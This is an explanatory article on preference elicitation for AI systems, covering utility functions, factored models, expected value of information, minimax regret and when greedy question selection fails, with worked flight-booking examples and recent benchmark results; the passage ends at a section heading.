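# Preference assessment as a bottleneck for AI applications: planning sequences of questions and designing how users answer them

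## What is preference assessment, and why is it a bottleneck?

Preference assessment means finding out what a person wants so that a computer system can make or recommend decisions for them. Most of its theory comes from decision analysis, whose practitioners studied how to question people about their preferences long before software asked the questions. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up because they wanted systems that could serve many different users without a human analyst.

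*Elicitation of Factored Utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2008), a survey of the field, uses the example of software that books flights. The software needs data on which flights exist, what they cost and how likely each one is to run late. These facts are the same for every traveller, so engineers can model them once. But travellers want different things. One will pay a great deal to avoid a connection, while another would happily make two extra stops to save a hundred dollars. Until the software has information about a traveller's preferences, it can predict the consequences of every booking but has no basis for choosing the best one. Braziunas and Boutilier call this the "preference bottleneck".

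Earlier papers also distinguish preferences from facts. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, observed that preferences can vary widely between users while everything else in the decision stays fixed, and for that reason ranked elicitation among the more important problems facing AI. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, noted that an analyst can get probabilities from experts or data by well-understood methods, but has to get preferences from each user separately.

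Chajewska and colleagues used the example of prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome. A pregnant woman could have chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but it is more accurate and doctors can perform it earlier. To avoid the work of asking each patient, clinicians had often applied a single "universal" set of preferences to everyone, which led to a uniform recommendation to test every woman over 35. When Chajewska and colleagues analysed the decision, they found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so it could differ between two women of the same age facing the same probabilities.

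A system can learn a user's preferences by asking questions, watching what the user does, or generalising from other users who behave similarly, as many recommender systems do. *Preference assessment* covers all three, and *preference elicitation* is the part in which the system asks questions. In *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) note that methods based on behaviour often need a lot of data to support any strong conclusion. This is a serious limitation when the user books only two flights a year. A question can settle the matter at once, but it takes the user's time and patience.

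### Why a ranking is not enough

The obvious thing to ask a traveller for is a ranking: first class over business class, business class over economy. For many purposes this is too little, and Braziunas and Boutilier argue that a system should assess numbers instead. The numbers form a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a score for how strongly the user prefers it. By convention the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If a decision d leads to outcome s with probability Pr(s | d), its expected utility is the average score of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

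EU(d) = Σ Pr(s | d) · u(s)

The system should choose the decision for which this is highest.

The *standard gamble*, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, gives a score of 0.7 a meaning that the user could recognise. Suppose that first class is the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and economy is the worst, with a utility of 0, and that everything else about the flight is equal. The traveller can either take business class for certain or enter a lottery that gives first class with probability p and economy otherwise. Almost anyone would enter the lottery when p is 0.99, and almost no one would when p is 0.01. The traveller is indifferent between the two options at some value of p in between. If that value is 0.7, business class has a utility of 0.7, because the lottery is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

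The same traveller might have to choose between a confirmed business seat on one airline and a place on another airline's upgrade list, with a 60% chance of first class and a 40% chance of economy. If first class is worth 1 and economy 0, the upgrade list is worth 0.6, so a traveller who values business class at 0.7 should take the confirmed seat. A second traveller, who finds business class only slightly better than economy and values it at 0.4, should take the upgrade list. Both travellers rank the three classes in the same order, so software that had only the ranking could not have advised either one. This kind of risk is hard to avoid, since every flight has some chance of arriving late.

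Price causes a similar problem. Two travellers may both prefer business class, but one might pay at most $50 extra for it and the other up to $900. A ranking of classes doesn't show this difference. When nothing is uncertain, a ranking of complete packages, fare included, would in principle be enough, but the user would have to rank a great many combinations of class, fare, duration and so on.

### Too many outcomes

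Braziunas and Boutilier name two difficulties in learning a user's utility function, one of which is the number of outcomes. Even a simple description of a flight, with three classes, three possible numbers of connections, five bands of duration and five levels of delay, gives 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 outcomes, each with its own utility. Adding five bands of departure time brings the total to 1,125, and adding five bands of fare as well brings it to 5,625. Because each new attribute multiplies the total, the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

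Real products can have even more configurations. Boutilier and colleagues modelled car rental with 26 attributes, such as the size of the car, the manufacturer and the luggage capacity, which gave 61,917,360,000 configurations. A customer scoring one per second without stopping would need nearly two thousand years to score them all.

No one's preferences are really a list of 62 billion unrelated numbers, though, and the way out is to use whatever structure they have. The simplest assumption is that each attribute contributes to the total independently of the others. A utility function of this kind is *additive*:

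u(flight) = f₁(class) + f₂(connections) + f₃(duration) + f₄(delay)

The flight example now needs 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16 numbers instead of 225, and the questions are easier because the user can think about one attribute at a time. Some further questions are needed to find out how much each attribute matters relative to the others. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009), a set of talk slides, illustrates this with a car, giving colour a weight of 0.3, number of doors 0.2 and power 0.5.

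The trouble is that attributes interact. Consider class and duration. On a one-hour flight, a wider seat hardly matters. On a ten-hour flight it may decide whether the traveller sleeps. Some plausible utilities would be:

| | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ten hours | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The upgrade is worth 0.05 on the short flight and 0.50 on the long one. An additive function cannot reproduce this, because it values the upgrade at f₁(business) − f₁(economy), which does not depend on duration. The closest fit is a value of about 0.275 for every flight. If the higher fare costs the traveller the equivalent of 0.2, software using the additive function will waste this traveller's money by buying business class for the one-hour flight.

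We can use gambles to check for this problem. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of a short business flight and a long economy flight, and another gives equal chances of a short economy flight and a long business flight. Both give a 50% chance of each class and a 50% chance of each duration, so a person with additive preferences must be indifferent between them. The traveller in the table prefers the second lottery, which is worth 0.775, to the first, which is worth 0.55.

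*Generalised additive* models, usually shortened to GAI for generalised additive independence, keep the sum but let each term cover a small group of attributes. For the flight one might write

u(flight) = f₁(class, duration) + f₂(connections, delay)

where the second term allows for the fact that a delay does more harm when there is a connection to miss. This takes 15 + 15 = 30 numbers, about twice as many as the additive model and still far fewer than 225. The groups may also overlap, so that duration could appear in a third term with some other attribute. The economist Peter Fishburn worked out when such a model is accurate, and his condition extends the lottery test: the user must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within every group. Utility functions built as sums in this way, additive or generalised, are called *factored*.

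Boutilier and colleagues used 36 terms, none covering more than five attributes, to reduce the car-rental problem from 62 billion numbers to 435. Their second example, buying a house, went from 47,775,744 configurations to 160 numbers. Its terms captured interactions such as a pool that requires a large yard and a fence, or a yard that matters less when there is a park nearby. The researchers chose these groupings themselves, so the reduction is only as good as the match between the groupings and what a given buyer cares about. A GAI model can represent any utility function if one term may cover every attribute, but it then needs as many numbers as before.

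How much of this machinery to use is a matter of judgement. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, recommended GAI models as a balance between simplicity and applicability, and devised a way to assess them with "local" questions about a few attributes at a time. Four years later, Boutilier qualified this view in his slides, concluding from a user study that additive models are not realistic but that the full procedure for eliciting GAI models soundly is "overkill".

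### Numbers that people cannot easily give

Factoring reduces the number of questions, but it helps much less with the other difficulty, that people are poor at putting numbers on their preferences. The standard gamble has an exact meaning but is a strange question to answer. Chajewska and colleagues describe a typical medical version, in which an interviewer asks people to imagine a health condition that limits them in certain ways. The interviewer asks whether they would take a new drug that cures the condition with some probability and otherwise kills them painlessly, then changes the probability and asks again until the answer flips.

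They report that people need training before they can answer such questions, and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers. Different elicitation techniques produce very different utilities for the same person, and the order in which the interviewer moves through the probabilities also affects the final number. This is partly because people make more errors as the two options get closer in value, so their answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which the method is meant to find. The 0.7 in the flight example is therefore best read as approximate.

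Fatigue adds to the difficulty. The prenatal model left more than seventy realistic outcomes, and few patients would sit through an interview that assessed each one with a series of gambles. Chajewska and colleagues concluded that it is virtually impossible to elicit a person's exact utility function.

A good decision rarely requires knowing the user's whole utility function. If no available flight has two connections, the traveller's feelings about two connections don't matter. If one flight is cheaper, faster and more punctual than the rest, hardly any of the traveller's preferences matter. Boutilier and colleagues say that a system can often make a near-optimal decision with a fraction of the information needed for the optimal one. A system can therefore stop asking questions early and choose under uncertainty, either by averaging over the utility functions the user might have or by minimax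 regret, which means picking the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. It only needs to find the few facts about the user that would change its decision, and to judge whether each is worth the trouble of asking.

### What the 2008 survey left open

By the time of the survey, researchers had workable methods for small and medium-sized problems, but Braziunas and Boutilier listed scaling to larger problems among the remaining gaps. Factoring reduces the number of unknowns, but the system also has to compute a recommendation between questions, while the user waits. For the car-rental problem, computing one minimax-regret recommendation had taken 15 seconds on 2006 computers.

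Another problem was choosing a whole sequence of questions. Most methods chose whichever question looked best on its own. Boutilier had already shown in 2002 that this can fail, because some questions are worth asking only for the further questions they lead to. Planning such sequences was possible in theory but very demanding in practice.

The survey also called for new modes of interaction. Gambles and comparisons are easy to analyse mathematically, but they confine the user to the attributes in the catalogue. In his 2009 slides, Boutilier gives the example of customers who want a "safe" car. One means airbags, crash ratings and child restraints, and another means good brakes and high-performance tyres. The catalogue has no column for either idea, so a system that asks only about columns will make both customers translate what they want into the catalogue's attributes. Boutilier also objects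 that standard questions leave people no room to explore or form their preferences as they answer.

Active questioning and passive observation had mostly developed separately. Braziunas and Boutilier wanted methods that combined them, so that a system would not have to ask users about preferences it could learn by observing them.

The last gap on their list, the measurement of query costs, may be the most awkward. To decide whether a question is worth asking, a system has to subtract its cost from its benefit, which means measuring the user's annoyance on the same scale as the value of, say, a better flight. Boutilier's 2002 model includes this cost, which covers the mental burden on the user and the time the question takes, but he treated it as a known constant for each question to keep the model simple. His later slides add the cost of revealing private information. Without measured values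 for these costs, a system can be optimal in theory and still ask far too many questions, or too few.

### Why more capable AI does not remove the bottleneck

The language models of 2026 make preference assessment easier, but they don't remove the need for it. They can take a request in ordinary words, search the flights and make the booking. They also contain a great deal of information about what travellers usually want, such as sleep on long flights, which gives them a much better starting guess than a blank table of 225 numbers. But two travellers can type the same request, have the same booking history and still want different things. More reasoning about the same evidence won't distinguish them. The system needs more evidence, and often only the user can supply it.

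*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) measured the current gap between the two abilities. The benchmark consists of 130 deliberately incomplete requests to an agent that operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events in the life of one invented user, and it can put questions to a language model that plays this user. One request is to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent can find the restaurant in the log, but it has to ask for the time and the size of the party because the log doesn't contain them.

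Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation. It got 69.4% of the user-dependent choices right and succeeded on 47.7% of tasks, since a task counted as a success only if everything in it was right. It did better on details it could infer from the log (76.3%) than on details only the user could supply (51.3%). On average, a task contained 0.89 details of the latter kind, and the model sent the user 0.35 questions. In one failure, an agent that was asked to book a round trip but given no dates accepted the dates the app had filled in.

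These figures come from one persona and a simulated user, and the designers chose many of the hidden answers to differ from the app's defaults, so guesses were less likely to be right than in ordinary life. Newer models may also do better, especially at noticing when they should ask. Still, the gap between completing a task and completing it the way a particular user wants is wide, and it shows up elsewhere. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended clothes, films and books to simulated shoppers. When given a shopper's full preferences, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to learn them in up to five turns, shoppers ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time.

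## How does a system choose its next question?

The value of a question depends on what the system would do without the answer. A system therefore needs a rule for deciding while it is unsure what the user wants. It can then judge each possible question by how much the answer would improve the decision.

### Deciding while unsure

In an example from the 2008 survey by Braziunas and Boutilier, a traveller can take one of three flights, and the software has narrowed the traveller's utility function down to two candidates, u₁ and u₂. Utilities here are in dollars rather than on a scale from 0 to 1, so that we can later compare a question's benefit with its cost.

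| | Worth under u₁ | Worth under u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $400 | $350 |
| Flight B | $200 | $650 |
| Flight C | $300 | $600 |

Suppose the software gives u₁ a probability of 0.6 and u₂ a probability of 0.4. These probabilities are the software's *belief*. Flight C then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 600 = $420, while A and B both come to $380, so the software should book C. C has the highest expected utility because it is fairly good under both utility functions, though it isn't the best flight under either.

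If the software has no probabilities to work with, it needs another rule. *Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. That is A, which is worth at least $350, whereas C might be worth only $300 and B only $200. But A could still be a bad mistake, because if u₂ is right the traveller would have been $300 better off on B. *Minimax regret* takes account of such losses. The regret of a flight x under a utility function u is its shortfall from the best flight available, and its maximum regret is the largest shortfall under any utility function that the user might have:

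MR(x) = max over u of [ max over y of u(y) − u(x) ]

This comes to $300 for A, $200 for B and $100 for C, so minimax regret selects C.

### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the software can ask one yes/no question before it books. A traveller with u₁ would say yes with probability 0.8, and a traveller with u₂ would say yes with probability 0.1. The *expected value of information*, or EVOI, is the expected utility of the best decision after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best decision now. In the notation of Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, slightly simplified, it is

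EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) · EU\*(belief after r) − EU\*(belief now)

where r runs over the possible answers and EU\* is the expected utility of the best option under a given belief.

The chance of a yes is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the probability of u₁ from 0.6 to 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. The software would then book A, with an expected utility of about $396. A no lowers the probability of u₁ to 0.25, and the software would book B, with an expected utility of $537.50. The average over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.52 × 396.15 + 0.48 × 537.50 = $464. Without the question, the software would have booked C, with an expected utility of $420, so the question is worth $44.

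If the software could find out for certain which utility function was right, there is a 0.6 probability that it would book A and a 0.4 probability that it would book B, for an average value of $500. This is $80 more than it can expect without asking anything, so no question or series of questions can be worth more than $80.

All of the $44 comes from changing the booking. C remains the best choice as long as the probability of u₁ lies between one third and about 0.71. Imagine a weaker question, whose answers would move that probability to either 0.5 or 0.7. The software would learn something about the traveller but would book C in either case, so the EVOI is exactly zero. (Two such questions in a row might be worth something, which is the main weakness of judging questions one at a time.)

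Chajewska, Koller and Parr built their 2000 method on EVOI. Their algorithm starts from a prior, the belief held before any questions, which it might learn from the utility functions of similar people. At each step it asks the question with the highest EVOI and updates its belief. A typical question asks whether the utility of some outcome is above a certain value, so a patient doesn't have to find the exact point of indifference. The algorithm stops once the expected loss from its current recommendation is small enough.

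### When to stop asking

A question is worth asking only if its EVOI exceeds its cost. If the traveller would value the time and patience needed to answer at $10, the software should ask the question, because its EVOI is $44. If the traveller would value them at $50, the software should book C without asking.

A simpler test needs no probabilities. Suppose two flights remain, and whatever the traveller turns out to want, one can be better than the other by at most $20. Booking the wrong one loses at most $20, so further questions can't gain more than that. If one more question costs at least $20, the software should stop, even though it still doesn't know which flight the traveller would prefer. The expected gain is usually smaller. If there is only a 10% chance that the second flight is better, finding out is worth at most $2.

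Methods based on regret use a test like this to decide when to stop, asking questions until minimax regret falls below some tolerance. Boutilier and colleagues note that a system could instead continue until regret reaches zero, which proves that the recommendation is optimal, or until further improvement is no longer worth the extra interaction. All of these rules except the zero-regret one need someone to say how much loss or annoyance is acceptable, and designers have mostly assumed those figures instead of measuring them.

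### Reducing uncertainty instead

EVOI can take a lot of computation because, for every candidate question and every possible answer, the system has to update its belief and then solve the whole decision problem again. Many systems therefore use a criterion that is faster to compute. They ask the question expected to reveal the most about the user's utility function, whether or not that information affects the decision. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The *expected information gain* of a question is how much its answer would reduce the entropy of the system's belief, on average.

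*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

EIG = (entropy of the answer) − (average entropy of the answer if the utility function were known)

The first term is largest when the answers are equally likely, so these systems tend to ask questions that divide their belief evenly between the possible answers. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that comes from noise. For the yes/no question above, the first term is almost exactly one bit, because the chance of a yes is 0.52. Even if the software knew the utility function, it couldn't be sure of the answer, and this remaining uncertainty averages 0.62 bits. Subtracting it leaves an expected information gain of 0.38 bits.

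Without the second term, a system may ask irrelevant questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of a system trying to learn someone's taste in films. If it looks only for answers that are hard to predict, it may ask about ice cream, because people vary a great deal in which flavour they like, even though the answer reveals nothing about their taste in films.

Expected information gain avoids the ice-cream mistake but allows a similar one. Suppose all three flights have both window and aisle seats free, half of travellers prefer each kind of seat, and seat preference is independent of u₁ and u₂. The software could ask about seats or ask directly whether the traveller prefers flight A or flight B. If the traveller answers direct questions correctly, the numbers are as follows.

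| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected information gain | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or vanilla? | 1.00 bits | 0 | $0 |
| Window or aisle? | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | $0 |
| The survey's yes/no question | 1.00 bits | 0.38 bits | $44 |
| Flight A or flight B? | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | $80 |

Software that maximised information gain would ask about seats first, because the answer would reduce uncertainty about the traveller's preferences more than the answer to any other question in the table. But the seat preference has no bearing on which flight to book. With dozens of attributes, a system could ask many such questions before reaching one that affects the booking.

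Market researchers developed a geometric version of the same idea, called *polyhedral* methods. They developed it for conjoint analysis, in which they infer the value of product features from people's choices. Each possible utility function is a point in a space with one dimension for each unknown number. Each answer makes a flat cut through the space and rules out the utility functions on one side, so those that remain form a polyhedron. A polyhedral method chooses questions that shrink this polyhedron as fast as possible.

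Boutilier and colleagues analysed a simple relative of these methods, which they call "halve largest gap". The system keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number in the utility function, finds the number with the widest gap, and asks whether it lies above or below the midpoint. If there are n unknown numbers and the gaps initially allow a regret of at most m, then n × log₂(m/ε) questions are guaranteed to bring minimax regret down to ε. But with 100 unknown numbers, even a tenfold reduction could take about 330 questions.

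Reducing uncertainty does make sense when the system has no particular decision to make. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate what a whole population prefers, so information about preferences is itself the goal. It also weights each question's expected information gain by the chance that people will answer it, since a question that everyone skips is useless. A travel assistant that is likely to book many different flights for one person might reasonably ask about seats too, because the answer will matter on some later trip.

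Other systems use entropy to stand in for decision quality. *QUIVER* (2026) helps a user search for designs that balance several objectives. At each step it can evaluate another design or ask the user one of two kinds of question, and it takes the action with the greatest expected improvement per unit of cost. Improvement means a gain in expected utility for an evaluation and a reduction in entropy for a question. Using entropy does little harm if every preference in the model affects the choice of design. However, the two scores are in different units, so the balance between asking and evaluating depends partly on how the system's designers scaled them.

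### Asking about the current best option

The *current-solution* strategy keeps questions relevant with little computation. The system finds the option with the smallest maximum regret, which it would recommend if it had to stop now, and then the alternative that could beat that option by the most. In the flight example these are C and A, because the most the traveller could lose by taking C is $100, which happens if u₁ is right and A was available. The system asks the traveller to choose between them. Either answer reduces regret to zero, because preferring A shows that u₁ is right and the system books A, while preferring C shows that u₂ is right and it books B.

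Larger problems are rarely as easy to resolve. If the user prefers the current recommendation, the answer eliminates the utility function under which it looked worst, and minimax regret usually falls. If the user prefers the alternative, regret may not fall, although the answer still narrows the possibilities. The strategy is a rule of thumb and has no guarantee like the one for halving gaps.

Boutilier and colleagues tested the current-solution strategy against halving gaps on the car-rental and house-buying problems. They used questions about upper and lower bounds, so in their version each question was about the most uncertain number that affected either the recommendation or its rival. They averaged each result over 45 simulated customers. On car rentals, the recommendation could at first fall short of the best car by about 18% of its value. This figure was below 2% after 80 current-solution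 questions and almost zero after 160. On houses, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

Halving gaps did much worse on car rentals, which the researchers attributed to its using questions on cars that don't exist. For example, the catalogue contained no luxury sedans with four-cylinder engines, but the strategy chose questions without taking this into account. A variant that looked for the most uncertain car among those actually available did significantly better. The researchers concluded that polyhedral methods alone would not work well in this setting. They had tested only the simplest polyhedral method, but any method that ignores the catalogue can have the same problem.

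Finding the exact current-solution question took 83 seconds on average for car rentals. When the researchers stopped the computation after five seconds, the questions were almost as good. On problems small enough to allow a comparison, the strategy also performed almost as well as a much slower one that computed the average reduction in regret for every available question. However, all the simulated customers answered perfectly, and few real customers would answer 80 questions to rent a car. The researchers thought such numbers were more reasonable for high-stakes purchases.

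### Shortlists that double as questions

Shopping sites usually show several options at once. The list should contain something the user will want, since the user may buy or leave at any moment. The user's choice from the list also reveals something about their preferences. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that under fairly general assumptions, the best list to recommend is also the best question of the form "which of these do you prefer?" Under those assumptions, the system doesn't have to include poor options to learn more about the user.

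The proof compares two ways of valuing a list. As a recommendation, its value is the expected utility of whichever item the user picks. As a question, its value is the expected utility of the best item in the whole catalogue once the system has learned from the pick. The second value can't be lower than the first, because the system always has the option of giving users exactly what they picked. For pairs of flights, with a traveller who makes no mistakes, the values are:

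| Pair shown | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $500 | $500 |
| A and C | $480 | $500 |
| B and C | $440 | $500 |

The traveller's choice from any pair reveals which utility function is right, so all three pairs are equally good questions. A and B are also the best pair to recommend. C is the best single flight because it is a compromise, but a traveller who can choose between two flights has less need for one. A site that listed its top two flights by expected utility would include C and do worse.

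Each item in any list can be replaced with whatever the system would recommend if the user picked that item. The pair A and C becomes A and B, since a traveller who picks C must have u₂ and would be better off on B. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the new list's value as a recommendation is always at least as high as the old list's value as a question. So no question can be worth more than the best recommendation list, and that list is worth at least as much when used as a question.

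This makes good questions much easier to compute. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), an exact search on a catalogue of 506 items took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best recommendation list. Repeating the replacement step until the list stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, although this can stop at a list that isn't the best. Building the list one item at a time took 0.93 seconds. For the flights, building the list this way would choose C first and then A, giving $480 out of a possible $500.

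The theorem assumes that the user has a stable utility function whose general form the system knows. Viappiani and Boutilier call this a "methodological convenience" and accept that people often construct preferences as they decide. The theorem also covers only the next question, not a sequence. It still holds if users choose wrongly at a constant rate, as long as the system may show fewer items than the maximum. In a more realistic model, users make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The error rate falls from about 27% to under 1% as the difference in value grows fivefold. Under this model, the best recommendation list is only close to the best question, but the loss from using it is bounded.

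A system might do better to ask about something other than a shortlist, such as the purpose of the trip. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, compared "which of these k decisions is best?" with every possible question that has k answers. They proved that if the system can ask only once, none of those questions has a higher EVOI than the best question of this kind. The proof again works by replacement. The survey's yes/no question leads to flight A after a yes and flight B after a no, so the software can ask "A or B?" instead, which raises the EVOI from $44 to $80.

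Cohn and colleagues assume a finite set of decisions and a system with a probability distribution over what each is worth. They limit the number of answers to a question but not its content. Their most important assumption in practice is that the user always identifies the better decision. If the traveller picks the wrong flight with probability e, the value of "A or B?" is 80 − 240e dollars. This falls to $44 at an error rate of 15%, above which the original yes/no question is better. Comparing two complete itineraries is harder than answering a simple yes/no question about, say, luggage, so users of a real system could easily exceed this error rate.

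When the system can ask more than one question, choices between single options are no longer enough. If a traveller might rank four flights in any order, two questions of the form "this flight or that one?" can eliminate only two of them. The software could instead ask which pair contains the best flight and then ask the traveller to choose within that pair, which always finds the best of the four. Cohn and colleagues prove that questions about sets of decisions are always sufficient. They also point out that people would find such questions hard unless the sets matched familiar categories. Choosing between morning and evening flights, for example, would be easier than choosing between two arbitrary lists of twenty flights.

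### Probabilities or guarantees

EVOI and expected information gain both require a prior, while the current-solution strategy needs only limits on what the user might want. Researchers disagree about whether a system should rely on a prior or on such limits. The first argument for using regret is that good priors are hard to find. A hospital may have utility functions from earlier patients, as Chajewska and colleagues envisaged, but a company with a new product often has nothing comparable, and its designers must guess. Boutilier and colleagues argue that reasonable priors over the utility functions of a wide range of users are hard to develop, and that the approximations needed to compute with them undermine their theoretical advantages.

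Bounds are easier to obtain. Most people could say, for example, that a direct flight is worth between $50 and $300 to them. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, designed simple questions for obtaining such bounds, in which the user compares two partial descriptions of outcomes, or one partial description with a gamble. Each answer adds a constraint on the utility function. As in their 2005 method, most of the questions are local, because people have trouble comparing outcomes that differ on more than five or six attributes.

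Maximum regret also guarantees a limit on the loss, which some customers want. Boutilier and colleagues describe companies that used automated procurement tools and did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds of doing so were low. A recommendation that was good on average did little to reassure them. A maximum regret of $100 means the loss cannot exceed $100, provided that the true utility function is among those the system is still considering.

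This guarantee can lower expected utility, because the rule ignores how likely each utility function is. Suppose the software is 95% sure of u₁. Flight A then has an expected utility of $397.50 and C only $315, but minimax regret still selects C. The traveller gives up $82.50 on average for protection against a 5% risk. But that protection could be worth having if the 95% figure is a poor guess, since booking A when u₂ is right loses $300.

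Adding an option that won't be chosen can also change which option minimax regret recommends. Suppose we add a flight D that is worth $650 under u₁ and nothing under u₂. The maximum regret of C rises to $350, because C is worth $350 less than D under u₁, while the maximum regret of A stays at $300. The software therefore switches from C to A, although it has learned nothing about the traveller and isn't going to book D. With the original beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, expected utility would still favour C. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and the common complaint that the rule is too cautious. They reply that a few well-chosen questions reduce regret to very low levels, where the choice of rule matters much less.

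That reply depends on accurate answers. The survey's yes/no question is worth $44 to a system with probabilities but nothing to one that relies on strict bounds, because either utility function could produce either answer, so neither can be ruled out. The second system could treat each answer as conclusive anyway, but then a single mistake may permanently rule out the user's true utility function, and the guarantee no longer holds. A Bayesian system would only lower that function's probability, and later answers could raise it again. Since people often give inconsistent answers about their own preferences, this sensitivity to mistakes seems a stronger objection to regret methods than their pessimism. The Bayesian approach is therefore the better default where data on earlier users exist, and regret methods are most useful for large, unusual purchases by people who can check their answers.

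The two approaches can also work together. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using probabilities to decide what to ask and regret to decide what to recommend. A poor prior would then waste some questions, but it would not weaken the guarantee on the final choice.

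## When does choosing one question at a time fail?

EVOI and expected information gain both score a question as if the system had to decide straight after hearing the answer. Methods that choose questions this way are called *myopic* or *greedy*. Designers accept this shortcut because scoring a question exactly would require considering every sequence of questions that might follow it, which is usually too much computation (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1993, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*). But the shortcut can lead a system to ask nothing when it should ask several questions.

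Choosing one question at a time fails in the flight example if the software has two questions like the weak one, with independent errors. Asked alone, each would move the probability of u₁ from 0.6 to either 0.5 or 0.7 and has an EVOI of zero. But there is a 26% chance that both answers favour u₁, which would raise its probability to 0.78, and the software should then book flight A instead of C. Together the two questions are worth about $6, but a myopic system would ask neither, even if they cost a cent each.

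### A system that never asks

Boutilier's 2002 paper gives a more dramatic example with seven possible outcomes. The first six are arranged in a circle, so 6 is next to 1. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes in the circle and dislikes the other four, and the system considers all six neighbouring pairs equally likely. A loved outcome has a utility between 0.9 and 1, and a disliked one between 0 and 0.1, so we can use the averages, 0.95 and 0.05. Outcome 7 is a safe alternative with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.75 on average.

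The system can choose outcome 7 for certain, or it can choose one of six gambles, each with equal chances of two neighbouring outcomes. The gamble on outcomes 1 and 2 is worth 0.95 if the user loves both. It is worth 0.50 if the user loves only one of them, which is true for two of the other pairs, and 0.05 for the remaining three. Its expected utility is therefore

(0.95 + 2 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.35

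The other gambles come to the same figure, so the system should choose outcome 7 if it can't ask anything.

Suppose the system can ask whether outcome 6 is worth at least 0.9 to the user. If the user says yes, only the pairs 5–6 and 6–1 remain, and a gamble on either is worth (0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.725. If the user says no, four pairs remain and the best gamble is worth 0.50.

| What the user has said | Pairs still possible | Best gamble | Outcome 7 |
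|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't love outcome 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Loves outcome 6 | 2 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Loves outcomes 5 and 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Neither answer changes the decision. A different cut-off wouldn't help, because even if outcome 6 were worth 1, the best gamble would only equal outcome 7. Every question about a single outcome therefore has an EVOI of zero, and a myopic system chooses outcome 7 without asking anything.

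A system that kept asking would do much better. It could first ask whether the user loves outcome 6. If so, a question about outcome 5 identifies the pair. If not, a question about outcome 4 splits the four remaining pairs into two and two, and one more question identifies the pair. A third of users answer two questions and the rest answer three, for an average of 2.67. The system then chooses the right gamble, which is worth 0.95. Boutilier's planning method, which treats the whole interview as one problem, found question paths like these.

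Boutilier's model subtracts 0.02 for each question, which reduces the plan's value by about 0.05 on average and leaves the user about 0.15 better off than outcome 7 would. Both averages are calculated from his inputs rather than reported by him, and they ignore wrong answers and his model's discount for delay. At his error rate of 3%, about 8% of users would give at least one wrong answer. Even if all of them ended up with a gamble worth only 0.05, the plan would still beat outcome 7 by about 0.08 on average.

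### Value that grows as answers come in

A question's EVOI can rise after the user answers another question, so questions do not always have diminishing returns. In Boutilier's example, the question about outcome 5 is worth nothing at the start and 0.20 once the user has said that they love outcome 6.

Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that EVOI can lack diminishing returns even in very simple models, where each answer depends on one hidden fact and the errors are independent. The two weak flight questions are an example. Krause and Guestrin explain that it may take several observations to justify changing an action. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) notes that expected information gain does have diminishing returns under the same kind of independence, at least when the system chooses a set of questions in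 advance.

The failure also depends on which questions the system can ask. Suppose it could ask the user to choose between outcome 7 and the gamble on outcomes 1 and 2. There is a one-in-six chance that the user prefers the gamble, which would improve the result by 0.20, so this question has an EVOI of 0.033. A myopic system would ask it because that exceeds its cost of 0.02. If the user preferred outcome 7, the system would ask about another gamble. It would need 3.33 questions on average and gain about 0.13 after costs, nearly as much as the best plan.

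Better questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. By Cohn and colleagues' theorem on choices between decisions, no yes/no question could have an EVOI above 0.033 here. If each question lowered utility by 0.05, a myopic system limited to yes/no questions would therefore ask nothing, while the 2.67-question plan would still gain about 0.07.

### When greedy choice is good enough

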